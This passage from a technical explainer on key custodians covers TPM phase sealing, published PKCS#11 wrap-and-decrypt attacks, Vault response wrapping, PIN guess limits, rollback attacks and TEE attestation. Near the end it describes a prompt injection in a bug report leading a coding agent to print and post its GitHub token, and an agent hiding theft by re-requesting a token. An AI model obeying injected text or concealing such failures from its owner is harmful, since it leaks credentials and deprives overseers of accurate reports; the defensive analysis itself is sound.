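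If the agent uses P2 to encrypt the extracts it passes to phase 2, it needs P2 during phase 1, when an intruder could keep it. The agent can instead use a key pair, encrypting the extracts with the public key in phase 1 while the custodian withholds the private key until phase 2.

The custodian also needs a reliable way to determine which phase the job has reached. If one login can unwrap all three keys at any time, an attacker in phase 2 can request P1 and P3, and independent keys give no more protection than a shared one. With AWS KMS, a scheduler outside the agent can start each phase under a different login that can use only that phase's key-encryption key. The owner can instead use a single key-encryption key and wrap each phase key with a label, which AWS calls an encryption context. KMS decrypts the wrapped key only if the caller supplies the same label, and the owner's policy can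 restrict the phase 2 login to the label `phase=2`.

### Sealing a key to a phase of the boot

A computer's TPM can close earlier phases without a scheduler. It contains platform configuration registers, which hold hashes describing what the machine has started so far. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a measurement m, and the TPM then computes

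new value = H(old value ‖ m),

where ‖ means joining the two strings. The registers that record the boot return to their starting values only when the machine restarts.

An owner can seal a key to a register value. The TPM encrypts the key together with that value, and decrypts it only while the register holds the value. systemd, which starts and manages most system services on Linux, uses register 11 to mark the progress of the boot. According to *systemd-pcrphase.service(8)*, it extends the register with the strings "enter-initrd", "leave-initrd", "sysinit", "ready", "shutdown" and "final", in that order. The initrd is a small temporary system that runs first and unlocks the main disk.

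If the register holds v₀ after the kernel loads, the next two values are

v₁ = H(v₀ ‖ H("enter-initrd")) and v₂ = H(v₁ ‖ H("leave-initrd")).

While the initrd is running, the TPM can release a disk key sealed to v₁. Once the register reaches v₂, an intruder would have to find a measurement that turns v₂ back into v₁, which is infeasible because nobody can reverse H. The TPM will therefore not release the key to programs that start later from the main disk. But the kernel needs the key for as long as the disk is in use, so it keeps a copy in memory, where root can look for it.

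Arch Linux's *SYSTEMD-PCRPHASE.SERVICE(8)* explains that the mechanism requires the kernel to start through systemd-stub, a small program packaged with the kernel in a single file. The stub first measures the kernel into register 11, and without it the later services do nothing. On a machine without the stub, a key sealed to the register's value would open in every phase if nothing else extended the register. A kernel update changes v₀ and every value after it, so the owner must reseal the key or use a policy that accepts any register value the owner has signed.

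Progress Linux's *TPM2 PCR MEASUREMENTS* notes that administrators can define their own phases. After reading the letters, the insurance job could extend the register with "claims-phase-2", so that a key sealed to the previous value could no longer be unsealed. But anyone with permission to extend the register can do so early. An intruder with root access in phase 1 could extend it with the strings for phases 2 and 3 in turn and unseal both keys. The registers therefore give about the same protection as forward derivation. They prevent an intruder from unsealing the keys for earlier phases, but not those for later phases if the intruder has permission to extend the register.

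A restart also resets the register to its initial value. If the intruder has changed the program that runs phase 1 and nothing measures that program, the altered version will get P1 the next time the job runs.

### When one key can both wrap and decrypt

Phase keys also depend on the custodian using its key-encryption key only to wrap and unwrap other keys. Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed what happens in the standard HSM interface if the same key can also decrypt ordinary data. Suppose P3 is in an HSM, marked SENSITIVE but also EXTRACTABLE, to allow wrapped backups. An intruder has its handle, h_P, and the handle h_K of a key K that may both wrap and decrypt. Two calls are enough:

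1. Wrap(h_P, h_K) returns c = Enc_K(P3).
2. Decrypt(c, h_K) returns P3.

The HSM's rules permit both calls. The first produces an encrypted backup, as the owner intended. In the second, the module decrypts c because nothing in c marks it as a key rather than a document. The intruder doesn't have to break a cipher or open the device.

P3 is still marked SENSITIVE afterwards. The standard's designers had argued that rogue software couldn't compromise sensitive keys because nobody can switch that attribute off. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, found the same argument in the latest edition of the usage guide, from 2014. The attribute does stay on, but the intruder still gets a copy of the key.

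secgroup, the security research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, describes two ways around a ban on keys that can wrap and decrypt at the same time, and each needs a further patch. In the first, an intruder creates a key that may only wrap, uses it to wrap the target, changes its permission to decrypt and then decrypts the result. If the module prevents that change, the intruder can submit eight random bytes as though they were a wrapped key for DES, an old cipher with eight-byte keys. The module unwraps them into a key whose value the intruder doesn't know. The intruder then submits the same bytes again to get a second handle to an identical key, and lets one wrap and the other decrypt.

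The third attack works because a wrapped key carries no record of its permissions. Clulow called this a fundamental design flaw, since a caller can import the same wrapped key twice with different attributes. The two copies can even be in different HSMs, and then neither device can detect the conflict.

An intruder can also import a key of its own. If K may both encrypt data and unwrap keys, the intruder encrypts a key A of its choice under K, has the HSM unwrap the result, and gives the imported key permission to wrap. The intruder then has the HSM wrap P3 under A and decrypts the result on another computer with its own copy of A. Encrypting A is even easier with RSA, because anyone can use the public half of a pair whose private half is in the HSM. Clulow also found that callers could have a key wrapped under any public key they supplied, including one whose private half they held.

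PKCS#11 also let callers wrap a long key under a much shorter one, which they could then guess. Finding a 40-bit key takes about 2³⁹ guesses on average. Clulow cites a search of that size, done more than twenty years ago, that took 22 hours on a circuit board costing about $1,000.

### How many devices were vulnerable

Clulow analysed the written standard, but manufacturers could have fixed the problem in their own products. In *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens*, Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010) checked whether they had, using a program called Tookan. Tookan sends test requests to a device to learn which functions it supports, builds a model of the device from the responses, and uses a model checker to search for a sequence of permitted calls that reveals a protected key. It then runs that sequence on the real device, so a mistake in the model can't produce a false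 result.

Of the 17 commercial devices in the paper, nine were vulnerable, and the other eight offered severely restricted functions. A later table from secgroup lists 18 USB tokens and smart cards, of which ten were vulnerable. Tookan broke three of the ten with a version of wrap-and-decrypt. The other seven had a cruder fault and returned the value of a key they should have refused to reveal. Tookan reported only the first successful attack on each device, so more than three may have been vulnerable to wrap-and-decrypt.

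Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable to some attack. The safe devices avoided these attacks by leaving out key wrapping, so their owners could not use it to back up keys.

The researchers told the manufacturers at least five months before publishing. Steel's *The Tookan device API analyser* reports that RSA registered the flaw in its SecurID 800 token and issued a security advisory, and that Aladdin sent a two-page response. The other manufacturers hardly reacted. The counts don't show how common the flaw is today, because these devices are now old and most were small tokens rather than the large HSMs in data centres. Still, a tamper-resistant case and a widely used standard did not guarantee protection against a two-call attack that Clulow had published seven years earlier.

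### Trusted wrapping keys and separate roles

The most direct fix is to include a key's permissions in its wrapped form and protect both against changes. An intruder could then no longer import the same key twice, once for wrapping and once for decrypting. In *How to wrap it up* (2019), Dax, Künnemann and colleagues proposed such a format for PKCS#11 and formally verified it. According to Focardi and Luccio, the standard had not adopted this kind of wrapping by 2021. Some manufacturers have their own formats, but these may prevent an owner from moving keys to another manufacturer's device.

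PKCS#11 offers a simpler defence. The owner can mark a key WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED, and the module will then wrap it only under keys marked TRUSTED, a mark that only the security officer can give. In CloudHSM, according to AWS, nobody can remove the WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED attribute once it is set. But the protection is optional, and NVIDIA's *PKCS#11* documentation lists it as off by default. In AWS's command example, the unwrapped key is extractable and the protection is off, so an intruder with access to a suitable wrapping key could take the unwrapped key out of the HSM.

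AWS also recommends unwrap templates, lists of attributes attached to a wrapping key. The HSM applies the list to every key unwrapped with that key. If the caller asks for a conflicting attribute, the request fails, according to AWS's *How to unwrap a data key with a trusted key*. Focardi and Luccio say that templates give a false sense of security because a caller can change a key's attributes after unwrapping it. Their objection applies to permissions such as wrapping and decrypting, which callers can switch on and off. A template that makes a key non-extractable is more useful, since no caller can reverse that setting.

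Focardi and Luccio's own solution leaves the interface unchanged but gives separate roles to the people and programs that use it. Ordinary applications log in as normal users, key managers create the wrapping keys, and the security officer marks those keys as trusted. No production application may hold the login of a key manager or the security officer. The configuration has five rules, each of which blocks a way of obtaining the keys.

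| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every sensitive key is WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED or non-extractable from the start | Wrapping it under a key the intruder controls |
| The security officer marks only key managers' keys as trusted | Getting an intruder's key accepted as a wrapping key |
| Trusted keys may only wrap and unwrap, for as long as they exist | Wrapping a key and then decrypting the result |
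| Trusted keys are non-extractable from the start | Exporting a wrapping key and importing a copy that can decrypt |
| The HSM generates every trusted key itself | Using a wrapping key whose value the intruder already knows |

The rules work only if normal users can use the trusted keys without changing their attributes. AWS CloudHSM allows this because a key manager can share a key with other users while remaining its only owner.

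Focardi and Luccio checked the configuration with Tamarin, a program that proves security properties of cryptographic protocols. To simplify the proof, they let the attacker use every key that can encrypt or decrypt data, and treated any extractable key without WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED as already leaked. Both choices make the attacker stronger than a real one, so they don't weaken the result. Tamarin proved in about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop that the protected keys stay secret for any number of users, keys and sessions. The model includes only symmetric keys, so the proof doesn't cover Clulow's public-key attacks. The rules should block those too, since an intruder's public key wouldn't be marked as trusted. The proof also assumes that nobody has taken over a key manager or the security officer.

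In this configuration, trusted keys can't leave the HSM even in wrapped form, so an owner can't build a hierarchy in which one wrapping key protects another. Backing up the trusted keys to a second HSM requires the provider's own synchronisation, which is outside the standard.

Focardi and Luccio acknowledge that the configuration does not prevent misuse. In the insurance job, if all three phases shared one trusted wrapping key, an attacker in phase 2 could unwrap P3 into the HSM and use it there to decrypt the bank details without seeing the key itself. To keep the phases apart, the owner needs a separate HSM user and trusted wrapping key for each phase.

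## Releasing a secret only once

In the insurance job, the medical letters stayed closed only if the custodian did not unwrap P1 a second time. Many custodians offer a similar guarantee, but "once" can mean that a secret is delivered only once, that it is used only once, or that the number of attempts to unlock it is fixed.

| Promise | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery | How many times the custodian hands over the value | How often the recipient copies and uses it |
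| One use | How many operations anyone can perform with the credential | Which operation the caller chooses |
| Fixed attempts | How many guesses anyone can make at the PIN that unlocks the secret | What happens to the secret after a correct guess |

A custodian can ensure that it delivers a secret only once by deleting its own copy, but the recipient's copy of a database password works until someone changes the password. To limit the number of uses, either the custodian must keep the credential or the system that accepts it must reject it after the first use, as a website does with a password-reset link.

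### One delivery: response wrapping in Vault

Suppose a scheduler starts a new server that needs a private key for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. If the scheduler fetched the key from Vault and passed it on, the key could end up in the logs of every program along the way. HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* describes how Vault can send a reference in place of the key:

1. The scheduler requests a certificate and key from a path such as `pki/issue/claims`, and asks Vault to wrap the response for 60 seconds.
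2. Vault prepares the response, stores it under a new single-use token, and returns the token with its lifetime, creation time and the path of the request.
3. The scheduler passes the token to the new server.
4. The server looks up the token's details, checks the path, and exchanges the token for the key. The token then stops working.

The token is a bearer credential, so an interceptor who presents it first gets the key. The server's own attempt then fails, a sign that someone else may have the key. This detects theft but doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on how quickly the owner can make the stolen key useless. If it is a TLS key, the owner can revoke the certificate and issue another with a new key. If it decrypts old backups that the thief has already copied, replacing it won't stop the thief from reading them.

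An interceptor could try to hide the theft by wrapping the stolen key in a new token and sending that to the server. But Vault records the path that created each token, and the new token's path would be `sys/wrapping/wrap` instead of `pki/issue/claims`. For stored secrets, HashiCorp recommends comparing the exact path, because a server that checks only that the path starts with `secret/` would accept `secret/bar` in place of `secret/foo`. An interceptor could also keep the token and send nothing, so the server should raise an alarm when an expected token doesn't arrive, too.

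Some alarms will be false. If a server takes more than 60 seconds to start, its token will have expired, and someone must check Vault's audit log to see whether anyone used it. An AI agent that treated the failure as a glitch and requested another token would hide any theft from its owner.

Vault can also keep a secret wrapped for a long time. HashiCorp gives the example of a company's root certificate key. Auditors may want to know that nobody has seen the key, and they can look up its wrapping token to confirm that the token is still unused, without unwrapping the key.

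### Fixed attempts: recovering a key with a PIN

Someone who loses a phone may need to recover encryption keys using only a PIN they can remember. If a backup's encryption key came from a four-digit PIN alone, an attacker with a copy of the backup could try all 10,000 PINs on their own computer. Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* notes that requiring a slow calculation for each guess helps only up to a point, because the user's phone must do it too. Even at one second per guess, 10,000 guesses take less than three hours. Signal, Apple and WhatsApp therefore rely on a custodian that counts the guesses.

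Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes clusters of HSMs that protect encrypted copies of users' saved passwords. To recover a copy, the user logs in with an account password and a code from a text message, then proves they know a separate security code without sending it to Apple. Each HSM checks that the user has attempts left, and the cluster decrypts the copy if a majority agree. After several wrong codes, the user must call Apple to get more attempts, and after the tenth wrong code, the cluster destroys the copy.

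If all N codes are equally likely and an attacker tries k different ones, the chance of success is k/N. Apple asks users without two-factor authentication for a six-digit code by default, so the chance of guessing it in ten attempts is 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. With four digits, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. An attacker who could use all ten attempts on each of a million accounts would expect to open ten accounts with six-digit codes, or 1,000 with four-digit codes.

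People don't choose codes at random, though, so the attacker's chance is p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀, the sum of the shares of users who chose each of the ten most popular codes. If those shares added up to 5%, the attacker would open 50,000 of the million accounts, however many digits the codes had.

The limit must also bind the company that runs the service. Apple says it has destroyed the access cards that would let someone change the HSMs' firmware, and that any attempt to alter the firmware makes the cluster delete its private key. WhatsApp's HSMs make a backup key permanently inaccessible after a limited number of failed attempts, according to Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021). The WhatsApp app contains the public keys of the genuine HSMs, so it can detect a fake HSM. For Messenger, Cloudflare signs the HSMs' public keys and Meta countersigns them. In *The HSM-based Backup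 Key Vault* (2026), Meta promises to publish evidence of how it deploys each new group of HSMs.

If a service destroys the secret after too many failed guesses, anyone who can submit wrong PINs can make the owner lose it. This is one reason these services check an account login or a text-message code before accepting a guess.

### Splitting the guess limit across three TEEs

The first version of Signal's Secure Value Recovery depended on a single kind of TEE, Intel's SGX. As *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020) explains, the TEE stored a hash of the user's PIN with a random seed, and released the seed to anyone who sent a matching hash. An attacker who broke SGX could read both the stored hash and the seed.

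*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, SVR3, which uses three kinds of TEE at three cloud providers. The phone splits the secret into three shares and protects each with the user's PIN and a key held in one of the TEEs. To recover the secret, the phone sends a disguised form of the PIN to each TEE, which applies its key and returns a result that only the phone can interpret. The phone needs all three results to rebuild the secret. This exchange does not reveal to the TEEs the PIN or whether it was correct, so they count every attempt, and each deletes its key after a set number of attempts unless the phone has renewed the allowance.

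For n TEE clusters, of which an attacker may compromise up to t, Connell and colleagues give the maximum number of guesses as

⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋.

The n clusters answer at most nu requests in total, and each guess uses t + 1 answers, so an attacker gets at most nu/(t + 1) guesses. Signal has n = 3 and t = 2, so the limit is u. The proof assumes that every cluster enforces its limit, but a compromised cluster might not. This makes no difference with Signal's settings, because each guess needs an answer from every honest cluster. It would matter if two answers were enough (t = 1). With three clusters and u = 10, the formula gives 15 guesses, but an attacker who controlled one cluster could make 20 by pairing its unlimited answers with ten from each of the other two.

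An attacker who breaks all three kinds of TEE still has to guess the PIN, but can make unlimited guesses, so they can find a four-digit PIN in almost no time.

### One use: signature keys that must not sign twice

Some signature schemes become insecure if the same key signs two different messages. In the simplest of them, the owner of a key for three-bit messages creates two random strings for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all six. The signature on 000 is the three strings for 0. If the owner also signs 011 with this key, both strings for the second and third bits become public, and anyone can combine the published strings into valid signatures on 001 and 010.

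In practice, the owner signs a 256-bit hash of the message. After r signatures on unrelated messages with the same key, the chance that an attacker can forge a signature on a given new message is (1 − 2⁻ʳ)²⁵⁶. After two signatures, this is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁶, which is still too small to exploit. After four, it is about 1 in 15 million, so an attacker can make small changes to a malicious file until they can forge a signature on one version, probably within seconds.

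LMS and XMSS, two standard signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, use more compact one-time keys, which a single reuse weakens much more. Each scheme combines many one-time keys under one public key and uses a counter to record which have already signed. Kousidis (2026), in *Hash-based Signatures*, a draft internet standard on managing this counter, warns that signing twice with the same one-time key allows forgeries.

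NIST approved both schemes in October 2020 in Special Publication (SP) 800-208. According to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, the keys must be generated and used in hardware modules that do not allow export. The ban on export protects these keys from theft, as it does most keys, but it also keeps one-time keys from being reused after a backup is restored. Suppose an HSM makes a backup after 5,000 signatures, produces 200 more and then fails. If a replacement HSM starts from the backup, its next 200 signatures will reuse one-time keys.

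The export ban leaves an owner with no ordinary way to recover from losing an HSM, and manufacturers and users objected. Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that NIST planned to permit export with safeguards. In the discussion that followed, Sebastien Riou of PQShield, a cryptography company, proposed backing up the secret part of the key separately from the counter, which isn't secret. Simo Sorce of Red Hat replied that this would make it easier to reuse the secret part with the wrong counter. He preferred to give each HSM its own small block of one-time keys, so that no two devices could ever use the same key. If an HSM failed, the owner would lose the remaining keys in its block.

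Sorce also questioned whether LMS was worth the trouble, since NIST had standardised SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that needs no counter. Jeff Andersen answered that CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms, does not allow SLH-DSA. NIST was still revising the rule in April 2026, according to the programme entry for the ICMC conference talk *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026).

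Even signature schemes without a counter can limit how many times a key may be used. NIST's draft *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited-Signature Use Cases* (2026) proposes smaller signatures for software releases but limits each key to 2²⁴ signatures, or about 16.8 million. NIST leaves users to stay within that limit. A publisher who signs a few releases a day will never reach it, but a hijacked caller making 100 requests a second would reach it in just under two days. The custodian therefore needs to count these signatures too, although it doesn't have to track individual one-time keys.

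### One-time programs

In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked whether an owner could give someone a program that runs on one input and never again. Such a program could contain a signing key and let an offline machine sign one release but not a second.

Software alone can't ensure that a secret is released only once, because the recipient can copy the program before running it and give the copy a different input. Encrypting or scrambling the code doesn't help, since a copy runs just as well as the original.

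Goldwasser and colleagues added a simple hardware memory that holds two strings. The recipient can read either string, and the device then erases the other. The owner converts the program into a garbled circuit, an encrypted form that needs one string for each bit of the input. For each bit, the owner stores two strings in a memory, one for 0 and one for 1. The recipient can read only one string from each memory, and so can run the program on only one input. A program that signs a 256-bit hash would need 256 memories, but they only have to keep their unread strings secret, not calculate anything.

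### Rollback and cloning

All of these limits, except for the memories that erase themselves, depend on the custodian keeping an accurate record of what it has already done. Suppose a custodian in a TEE allows ten PIN attempts. Its memory doesn't survive a power loss, so it encrypts the attempt count and saves it on the host's disk. The host's administrator copies this file while the count is zero, makes ten guesses, puts the old file back and restarts the TEE. The custodian wrote that file, so it accepts it and allows ten more guesses. After 1,000 restarts, the administrator has tried every four-digit PIN, which takes less than an hour and a half at five seconds per restart.

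In a rollback attack, the administrator replaces the custodian's stored data with an older version. In a cloning attack, the administrator starts several copies of the custodian from the same file, and each allows ten guesses. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) points out that a TEE protects a program only while it is running. Once the power is off, someone can roll back its stored data without leaving a trace.

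The same thing can happen by accident if an administrator restores Vault's storage from a snapshot taken just before a server used its wrapping token. The token will then work again until it expires, which is another reason to keep its lifetime short.

One defence is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase. Before answering a guess, the custodian saves its new state with the label v + 1 and then raises the counter from v to v + 1. After a restart, it accepts only a state whose label matches the counter, so the administrator's old file no longer works. To stop clones as well, the custodian must check the counter at every guess. When one copy raises the counter, the others find a higher value than they expected and shut down.

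Hardware counters are slow, and some wear out. Matetic and colleagues, who published the ROTE system in 2017, found that each increment of the counter Intel then offered with SGX took 80 to 250 milliseconds. The counter's memory failed after about a million writes, which a custodian writing once per second would reach in 12 days. Connell and colleagues, after consulting Intel, knew of no efficient secure counter for newer TEEs.

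ROTE stores each machine's counter in the TEEs of several other machines, so an attacker can't roll it back by restarting one of them. Updating a counter took roughly 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. According to Connell and colleagues, ROTE still needs permanent memory in hardware when machines join or leave the group. Nimble, a later system, uses a group of TEEs to log which version of a program's stored data is the latest. The data can stay on an untrusted disk because the program can detect an old copy. But Nimble doesn't defend against an attacker who physically tampers with the TEEs' memory.

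### Keeping the count in memory

SVR3 never writes its guess counts to disk, so there is no old file to restore. Because a server loses its data when it loses power, each of the three clouds runs a cluster of servers with identical copies. The servers agree on each change through a modified version of Raft, a standard method for keeping a shared log.

An attacker with physical access could still put a device between a server's processor and its memory and replace recent contents with older ones. In ordinary Raft, rolling back the lead server would give the attacker unlimited guesses. Signal's version links the log entries with hashes, so the other servers can detect if the lead server rewrites an earlier entry, and it requires more servers to agree than ordinary Raft does.

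Each production cluster has seven servers, and five must record a guess before the phone gets its answer. Any two groups of five share at least three servers, so if the attacker rolls back two, any new group of five still includes one that has a record of the guess. With an ordinary majority of four, two groups might share only one server, and the attacker would need to roll back only that one. The stricter rule means the cluster can survive only two crashed servers instead of three.

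Connell and colleagues measured the speed and cost of a test system for 10 million users, with five servers in each cloud. Storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took about the same, a delay that hardly matters to someone who has lost a phone. The servers cost $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year. With a single server and a single client, a request took only 1.47 milliseconds, so most of the delay in the full system comes from network communication.

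Signal doesn't let a new version of the server program copy data from the old one, because an administrator could then install a malicious version that collects everyone's secrets. Instead, each user's phone stores the secret again with the new version. An app update takes about 90 days to reach all users, and both versions of the server program run during that time. Unless the phone also deletes the old record, an attacker can make u guesses at each version.

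## Releasing keys only to verified code in a trusted execution environment

Most HSMs perform only the operations that their manufacturer built in, such as signing and unwrapping. Signal's recovery service needed a system that could protect secrets while running Signal's own program, including its rules for counting guesses. A TEE can run such a program on an ordinary server. In most designs, the processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the server's operating system and administrators can't read. A remote key service can also check which program is running before it releases a credential.

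This flexibility comes with weaker separation. An HSM has its own processor and memory inside a tamper-resistant case, while a TEE shares a chip with software that may be hostile and usually keeps its data in ordinary memory modules. A key service that releases a key to a TEE is also exporting it, since the program inside receives the key itself. The owner accepts this because they have checked the program in advance.

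### What each kind of TEE protects

Intel's SGX protects one part of a program, the enclave, from the rest of the program and from the operating system. The developer has to divide the program in two, but the protected part can be small enough to review. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Existing software runs in these confidential virtual machines with few changes, but the owner has to trust the entire operating system inside.

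A server's hypervisor, the program that controls its virtual machines, can normally read everything in them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD removes this ability. A separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it straight to the memory controller. A table records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so the hypervisor can't swap pages unnoticed. But the hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or not run it at all, so there is no guarantee that a custodian in a trusted execution environment will answer requests.

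An AWS Nitro Enclave is a virtual machine with no disk, no network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. It runs on processor cores and memory taken from the customer's main virtual machine, called the parent, and can communicate only with the parent. This separation keeps out the customer's administrators and anyone who breaks into the parent, but AWS's own hypervisor and hardware enforce it, so the customer has to trust AWS instead of a chip manufacturer.

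Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a server that combines this mode with TDX encrypts the links between the CPU and the GPUs, and protects the model's weights, the prompts and the generated text throughout. A remote user checks a signed report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU.

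| TEE | What runs inside | Whom it keeps out | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Operating system, hypervisor, rest of the program | Intel, the enclave's code, whoever has physical access |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine with its operating system | Hypervisor, other virtual machines | Intel or AMD, everything in the virtual machine, whoever has physical access |
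| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine without network or disk | The parent and its administrators | AWS, the enclave's code |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | A model and its data | Hypervisor and other software on the host | NVIDIA, plus everything that the attached virtual machine requires |

### From a measurement to a released key

Suppose the payment program in the insurance job runs in a TEE and needs P3, the key to the bank details. The owner has reviewed one version of the program and wants only that version to receive the key.

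When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the code and data it loads. The result is called the measurement, m. On SEV-SNP it is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash, and changing one byte of the program produces a completely different value. A typical release then takes five steps:

1. The key service sends the program a random number n, called the challenge.
2. The program generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private half there. The public half is pk.
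3. The hardware signs a report containing all three values, σ = Sign_hw(m, n, pk), with a key that only genuine hardware should have.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that n is the number it sent and that m equals m*, the measurement of the reviewed version.
5. The key service encrypts P3 with pk and returns the result, Enc_pk(P3).

The host carries all these messages but can't decrypt the last one. If the report left out pk, the host could forward a genuine report, attach its own public key and receive P3. If the report left out n, the host could reuse one from an earlier run, which would matter if the private key from that run had since leaked. On Intel and AMD hardware, the report has only 64 bytes for n and pk, so programs put a hash of the two values there.

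RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, names the roles in this exchange. The TEE is the attester, and its signed report is the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as m*, and with endorsements, such as the manufacturer's certificates. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result, here by releasing the key. One service can be both verifier and relying party. If they are separate services, an attacker who can forge the verifier's results can get the key without attacking a TEE.

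### A release policy in AWS KMS

In AWS KMS, the owner puts the reference value in the key's policy. For the payment program, the main part of the policy might be:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/claims-payments"},
"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "4b7d...c2e1"}}
```

The caller must be logged in under the role `claims-payments`, and its request must include a signed report from a Nitro enclave with the right measurement. KMS acts as both verifier and relying party. It denies a request that has no valid report, according to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*. If it accepts the request, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and leaves the plaintext out of its response.

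KMS doesn't send a challenge first, so an intruder on the parent could submit a copy of a recent report. But only the enclave that made the report could decrypt the reply.

The condition applies to five operations, including Decrypt and GenerateDataKey, but not to Sign. An owner who wants only verified code to sign software releases could wrap the signing key and let the enclave decrypt it, but the key would then leave Amazon's HSMs. It is safer to release a short-lived login to the enclave, which uses it to request signatures from KMS. The signing key stays in the HSMs, although the login is itself a bearer credential.

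The owner can also write the policy around other measurements, which AWS calls platform configuration registers (PCRs), after the registers in a TPM.

| Measurement | What it identifies | Consequence for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The complete enclave image | Every update needs a change to the policy |
| PCR1 | The kernel and startup code | The application can change without affecting the value |
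| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | The enclave works only on one virtual machine |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | Updates need no policy change, but old versions still qualify |

Anjuna, which sells software for running programs in TEEs, describes the last two. With PCR8 alone, anyone who holds the certificate's private key can sign a program that prints P3, and KMS will release the key to it. The owner therefore has to protect the signing key as well. PCR0 avoids this but requires a policy change for every security fix.

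Any other permission that lacks the condition allows it to be bypassed. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, flags such permissions as a high-severity fault because a compromised parent with permission to decrypt could use the key without the enclave. The AWS account's administrators are also a risk. If the key's policy lets the account's general access rules govern the key, any administrator of those rules can grant access without attestation, according to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*. An administrator who can edit the key's policy could replace m* with the measurement of another program, which could then use the key.

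### What a measurement doesn't reveal

The key service can tell from a matching measurement which code started, but not whether that code is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will accurately measure an image with a backdoor, and that a flaw in the guest's operating system remains as exploitable as on any other machine. To check the code, someone has to read the source, compile it and confirm that the compiled image has the measurement m*. The last step works only if compiling the same source always produces exactly the same file.

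The measurement also normally covers only what the TEE loaded at launch. If the payment program later downloads a script and runs it, m doesn't change. The designers can have the program measure each script before running it, as the systemd services did with boot phases, but this works only if the program correctly measures every script it runs.

The value m also does not identify the machine or its location. Attested TLS combines attestation with an encrypted web connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert this connection from the intended server to a compromised machine without the client noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include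 Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

### When the model and the credential share a TEE

Private Processing is an example of confidential inference, in which a model runs in a TEE so that the operator can't read users' prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a similar purpose. An iPhone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, so outside researchers can inspect the software that will handle the request. In both designs, the secret is text that the model has to read.

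A credential for a tool is different because the model never needs to read it. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached. A key service checks the machine's attestation and releases a GitHub token, which the agent's program stores in an environment variable. The cloud operator can't read the token, but a prompt injection in a bug report could still make the agent print its environment variables and post the output on a public website.

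The TEE worked as designed. Its memory stayed encrypted, and the measurement was correct before and after the theft, because the reviewed code runs whatever commands the model writes. Also measuring the model's weights wouldn't help, because the measurement still wouldn't cover the bug report. Blocking outside connections would make the theft harder, but the agent needs access to at least GitHub and could post the token in a public comment there.

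The custodian therefore needs protection from the agent as well as from the host. The simplest protection is to run the custodian under a separate user account in the same virtual machine, but this fails if the agent gains root access, which is a real possibility for an agent that installs software and runs its own code.

SEV-SNP offers a stronger barrier through privilege levels inside the virtual machine. A custodian at the highest level can block the agent's operating system, which runs at a lower level, from accessing the custodian's memory. Root access in that operating system wouldn't be enough to expose the credential, but a vulnerability in the custodian's code could still expose it.

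The custodian can also run in its own TEE. The key service releases the GitHub token only to code with the custodian's measurement, so the agent's TEE can't obtain it. To open a pull request, the agent sends a request to the custodian, which calls GitHub with the token and returns the result. The custodian can be a few thousand lines of code that never runs commands from a model, so a person can review it. The agent's virtual machine, by contrast, contains a full operating system and whatever packages the agent has installed.

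The custodian could demand an attestation from the agent's TEE before accepting its requests. This would block other programs, including one that the host's administrator substituted for the agent. A hijacked agent would still pass the check, because its measurement is m_a regardless of what its context contains. Separating the two TEEs prevents extraction of the token, but the agent can still misuse it through the custodian.

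### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

These arrangements all assume that the hardware signs only true reports. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could break this assumption. They used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket, to observe or interfere with data passing to and from the processor. They also controlled the software outside the TEE, but a TEE is supposed to remain secure even when an attacker controls that software.

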